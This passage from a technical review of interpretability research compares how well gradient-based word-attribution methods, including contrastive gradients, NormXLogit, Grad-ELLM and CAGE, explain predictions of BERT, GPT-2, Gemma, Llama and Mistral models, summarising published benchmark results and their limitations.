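Only the first two correlations for size were significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the methods predicted the direction. Yet their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods did not reliably indicate causal effects. For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical. They correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effect and −0.054 with its direction, whereas the probe's raw weights correlated at 0.410 with direction.

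The experiment's scores explain the probe, but the effects come from GPT-2's own choice of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch to find out whether the features matter to the language model. The mismatch is important because a probe can use features that GPT-2 does not use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", so a score could be faithful to the probe and still fail the test. Scoring the features by the gradient of GPT-2's own logit difference would remove this ambiguity.

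They also made edits with a known effect, either appending a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether features whose activation had changed scored higher than randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. SHAP scores for individual sentences reached 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions. The deletions did usually affect the model, since GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A heatmap of words has a similar weakness when the evidence is a missing word.

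The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and it doesn't compare the learned features with raw coordinates, so it can't show which gives better explanations. Unlike gradients, learned features require training an autoencoder for the layer, and the scores leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Learning new dimensions may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a model's own neurons already give a sparse description of its computations. A neuron here is one coordinate inside a feed-forward block, after the activation function. Because that function acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the axes there would usually change the output, so there is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful than single embedding coordinates. *Matryoshka attribution* cites evidence that gradient × input can find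 neurons with causal effects when a method called RelP modifies the backward pass. Correcting the gradient may therefore improve the explanation more than finding new dimensions would, as with the repairs for layer normalisation in BERT.

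## Do the findings hold for large generative language models?

The findings hold only partly for large generative models. On two of three datasets, the gradient norm found influential words in a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters better than any other method tested. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it did worse than a random ranking on three of four datasets. The evidence is also weaker than for BERT, because most of it comes from erasure tests and none of these studies planted a shortcut.

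Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights. A company can use gradient methods to explain its own closed model, but outsiders can apply them only to open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Methods that remove words and measure the output probabilities don't require access to the weights.

### Choosing what to explain

A generative model has a logit for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so researchers must choose a token and a quantity to differentiate before taking a gradient.

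Let t be the token that the model produced. As with a classifier, one can take the gradient of the token's logit, z_t, or of its log probability, which doesn't change when all logits shift equally. One can also take the gradient of z_t − z_f, where f is one alternative token, called the foil.

Both softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so log p_t − log p_f = z_t − z_f. Comparing a token with a foil therefore gives the same scores with logits as with log probabilities. The scores can change if the probabilities themselves are used. If the token has a probability of 0.6 and the foil 0.001, the foil contributes almost nothing to the gradient of p_t − p_f, so the scores mostly explain why the model produced t at all.

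The target can also be a whole answer. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their word scores, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a multiple-choice option. It then computes gradient × input for each token of the question, once per option. Subtracting a token's score for option B from its score for option A shows how much more the token contributed to A than to B.

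This doesn't work for norms, just as adding them across output tokens doesn't. One must subtract the gradients first and then take the norm.

### "Barking" instead of "crying"

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced the comparison with a foil for gradient scores of language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than another such verb. When the comparison is with "crying", "dog" supports the prediction, and when it is with "walking", "stop" does.

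Their two contrastive scores for a token with embedding e are

‖∇(z_t − z_f)‖₁ and ∇(z_t − z_f) · e

An invented example shows how taking the difference changes the norm. Suppose the gradients with respect to "from" are (3, 1) for "barking" and (3, 0.8) for "crying", and those with respect to "dog" are (1, 1) and (−0.5, 0.4). For "barking" alone, the L1 norm is 4 for "from" and 2 for "dog". Subtracting the "crying" gradients reduces the norm for "from" to 0.2, because "from" supports both verbs almost equally, and changes the norm for "dog" only slightly, to 2.1.

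Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so it should score high. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over eleven types of sentence. It is 1 if such a word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters here, and GPT-Neo, a similar model, has 2.7 billion.

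| Word scores | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasing each token | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

Without a foil, the gradient methods were barely distinguishable from a random ranking. With one they improved, though not by much.

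Some of the ordinary scores' success came from favouring the last token. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word that rules out "mice" is "this", directly before the noun. For such sentences, ordinary gradient × input on GPT-2 scored 0.98. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "this upset child", its score fell to 0.35, below the random ranking's 0.40. The contrastive version scored 0.51 and 0.45, so it depended much less on position.

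Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. They left the gradient norm out of this study, partly because it has no sign and partly because it had done worse on the grammar test. The norm did do worse on that test with GPT-2, but with GPT-Neo the contrastive norm did slightly better than contrastive gradient × input.

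*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) used both contrastive scores as baselines for ALTI-Logit, a method that divides a logit among layers and tokens.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

A grammar test checks whether the scores pick the words a linguist would expect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) object in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that recent work on generative models had mostly measured this kind of plausibility. To test faithfulness without giving the model damaged text, they trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite parts of a text.

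In their test, Gemma-2b first labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the runner-up. The top 10% of tokens are then masked, and the editor fills the gaps with words meant to change the label. If the label stays the same, the share masked rises to 20%, then 30%, and so on up to 50%. A more faithful ranking should need fewer replaced tokens to change the label.

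Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unfamiliar if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the general instruction-tuned version of Gemma, masking the tokens with the largest gradient norms made 94.8% of SST-2 texts unfamiliar, compared with 1.4% when the smallest editor filled in the masked tokens. For a version fine-tuned on the task, hardly any texts counted as unfamiliar, however badly damaged. They interpret this as robustness, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models worse at detecting unusual text, which would produce the same figures.

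The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked across 200 texts and three editors. Lower is better. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered texts.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.9 | 31.3 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
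| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| Erasing each token | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

On the fine-tuned model, the L1 and L2 norms did best, with almost no difference between them. They beat a random ranking by 11–13 points on that model, but by only about 3 on the instruction-tuned model. On a third dataset, used for classifying news articles by topic, all the methods scored within about two points of a random ranking for both models.

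The test suits the gradient norm because the editor can replace a word with anything. The test therefore depends on sensitivity, meaning which words could change the label if replaced.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's setup put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because they used a baseline of zeros and only five steps. They also divided each label's scores by their Euclidean length before subtracting the runner-up's scores from the chosen label's, which can change the ranking. Suppose two words score 3 and 4 for the chosen label and 0 and 0.5 for the runner-up. Subtracting directly gives 3 and 3.5, so the second word ranks higher. Dividing first gives 0.6 and −0.2, which reverses the order.

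### The length of the embedding

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, use a different norm, the length of the word's embedding. The gradient norm depends on the rest of the text and on the output being explained, but the embedding norm is fixed for each token, so the word "excellent" gets the same score in every review and for every class, even if it has no effect on the model's output. They justify this choice with evidence that rarer and more informative words have longer embeddings.

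The full method multiplies the embedding norm by a logit. This logit comes from applying the classifier's last layer to the token's own final vector instead of the one that normally represents the whole text. In BERT, the token's vector contains information from all the other tokens. In Llama 2, it contains information only from that token and the ones before it, and the classifier normally uses the last token's vector. The logit for the fifth token is therefore the one the classifier would have given if the text had ended there. A word such as "the" could score high just because the text before it was positive.

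The table shows the average fall in confidence after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher values are better. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Method | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, BERT | MNLI, Llama 2 | MNLI, BERT | QNLI, Llama 2 | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.216 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.460 | 0.334 | 0.360 |
| Gradient × input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
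| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| Embedding norm | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 | 0.363 | 0.402 |
| Random | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 | 0.284 | 0.273 |

The gradient norm beat the random ranking for BERT on all three datasets and on a fourth that tests sentence similarity, but for Llama 2 it did worse than the random ranking on every dataset except QNLI. A test that kept only the highest-scoring words gave the same pattern. On SST-2, even the embedding norm, which uses no gradient, beat all three gradient methods for Llama 2.

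The comparison favours NormXLogit because only its scores have a sign. Abbasi and colleagues combined the dimensions with an L1 norm for all the gradient methods, including gradient × input, which removed the sign. The missing sign hardly explains why the gradient norm did worse than a random order, since a random order has no sign either. Part of the gap between the models may come from the test, which masked tokens for BERT but deleted them for Llama 2.

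Arras and colleagues also found the gradient norm only slightly better than random on a smaller Llama model, in a grammar test that removed no words. The result for the fine-tuned Gemma conflicts with this. These studies differ in the model, the output explained and how they altered the text, so we can't tell from them which difference explains the conflict.

### Slopes as weights for dimensions

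Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, uses gradients to decide how much each dimension counts. It works on the attention layers rather than the embeddings. An attention layer computes a vector vᵢ for each token i and passes on the weighted sum

o = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

where λᵢ is the attention that token i receives. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient w of the next token's logit with respect to o. The token's score for that layer is λᵢ(w · vᵢ), or zero if this is negative. The final score adds up the results for several layers.

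This is gradient × input applied to each token's share of the attention output. With the real attention weights, the shares would add up to o. But real attention often concentrates on very few tokens, so Grad-ELLM replaces these weights with similarities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This gives more tokens a noticeable score, but the shares no longer add up to o.

The accompanying test corrects a bias in an earlier one, which treated each score as the probability of keeping a token, or of removing it. Methods with generally high scores therefore kept or removed more text. On IMDB reviews, Grad-ELLM's scores implied keeping 62 tokens on average, and the plain gradient's implied keeping 21. The new test raises each method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36. The test then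 measures how much the next-token probabilities change when high-scoring tokens are removed or kept, for averages from 5% to 95%.

The figures below are averages over five datasets, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama 8B, removing | Llama 8B, keeping | Mistral 7B, removing | Mistral 7B, keeping | Llama 70B, removing | Llama 70B, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.878 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.467 | 0.385 | 0.603 |
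| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 | 0.366 | 0.601 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 0.510 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average score on all three models when tokens are removed, but its lead on Llama 8B comes from a single dataset, BoolQ. On the other four datasets, it averages 0.550 and last-layer attention averages 0.567. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because its number of layers was tuned for each dataset and model, using the same measures reported in the results. When the test held the attention pattern fixed while removing tokens from Llama 8B's input, the plain gradient did better than Grad-ELLM (0.516 against 0.500).

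The first two rows are almost identical, probably because both methods ran with Inseq's defaults, which combine the dimensions with an L2 norm. If so, "gradient × input" here is the length of the vector of products, not their sum, and we can learn little from the table about whether a dot product is better than a norm.

Gradients have a clearer advantage in speed. On IMDB with Llama 8B, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per text and the plain gradient took 0.63, while integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45. Value Zeroing, which zeroes the tokens' internal vectors one at a time, took 45 seconds.

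No published comparison has come to light that keeps a model of 7 billion parameters or more fixed and varies only the aggregation rule. Other studies from 2026 mostly compare gradients with different kinds of method:

- *ICE* (2026) compares gradient and attention scores on seven models and finds that the results depend on how the test alters the text. For one model on French text, the gradient scored 73.4% and attention 59.6%, while for another on German text the figures were 80.4% and 82.7%.
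- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes three gradient methods in a test on Llama 3.1 8B. Every method except the newly proposed one did much worse on IMDB, where the sentiment is spread over many words.
- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradient × input with LIME and others on six models, but with only seven prompts.

### When an answer depends on earlier output

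A model that reasons step by step writes intermediate results and then uses them. The usual way to explain its answer is to score the prompt for each token of the answer and add up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this method ignores how the prompt shaped the intermediate steps.

Gradients can't directly measure how the prompt affects the final answer through the tokens generated in between. At each step the model picks one token, which is then added to its input. This choice is discrete, so gradients can't be computed through it.

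The proposed method, CAGE, scores the prompt and all earlier output for every generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose an intermediate token depends 80% on prompt word A and 20% on word B, and the answer depends 10% on A, 30% on B and 60% on the intermediate token. Counting only the direct scores, B matters more, 0.3 against 0.1. CAGE also passes on the intermediate token's share:

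A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

For longer outputs, the same calculation adds up the influence along every chain of tokens. If the matrix A holds the direct shares, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. The sum is finite because tokens depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The only gradient method they tested was integrated gradients, alone or multiplied by attention. They removed the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt one by one and measured the probability of the original output, so lower is better. On questions that require several steps, CAGE lowered the result for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.395 to 0.361 on Qwen 3 8B. Replacing one sentence at a time did better even without CAGE, at 0.341 and 0.305.

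They also added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the relevant ones received roughly equal shares of the score. For integrated gradients, CAGE raised the proportion of sentences that passed from 0.551 to 0.635 on Llama 3 3B but lowered it slightly on two of the other three models. CAGE improved the sentence-replacement method much more, for example from 0.237 to 0.420 on Llama 3 3B.

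Rescaling loses information because every generated token passes on a total influence of 1, whether the prompt nearly determined that token or barely affected it. Dropping negative scores also hides words that made an intermediate step less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative values made the totals unstable.

### Can a slope predict the effect of removing a word?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the more basic objection that a gradient can predict the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear over such a large change. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and a user may have no way to tell whether it holds for a given model.

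As with erasure tests, another problem with removal is that training may not have included texts with missing words. The paper therefore requires that an explanation predict a change in the logit close to the observed one, and that training have covered the kind of change made to the input. If gradient × input predicts a fall of 3.0 and the logit falls by 1.2, the error is 1.8, and the explanation fails unless the tolerance is at least 1.8.

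Steerling-8B, the paper's own model, was trained on masked text, so leave-one-out can score its input words without a gradient. The paper bases its argument against gradient scores on earlier research it cites, not on a new experiment comparing them with leave-one-out scores. But the results for Llama 2 fit that argument well.

A ranking can be useful even when the predicted sizes are wrong. Suppose removing three words would lower the logit by 3, 1 and 0.2, and the gradient predicts 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The predictions are too small, but the order is right, and a developer looking for a shortcut mainly needs the order. The fine-tuned Gemma shows that this can happen in practice. Its training did not prepare it for missing words, yet on IMDB, ranking words by the L1 norm required changing 30.6% of tokens, compared with 43.2% for a random order. Those changes replaced whole words, so local slopes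 carried information about much larger steps.

This reply doesn't refute the paper's main claim that ordinary training offers no guarantee. The same test on the instruction-tuned Gemma showed a much smaller advantage, and a user could not have detected the difference from the scores alone. A user can check the few highest-scoring words by replacing each with another that fits the sentence, which takes one forward pass per word and keeps the text natural. For a 1,000-token prompt, checking the top ten takes ten passes, while masking every token in turn takes a thousand.
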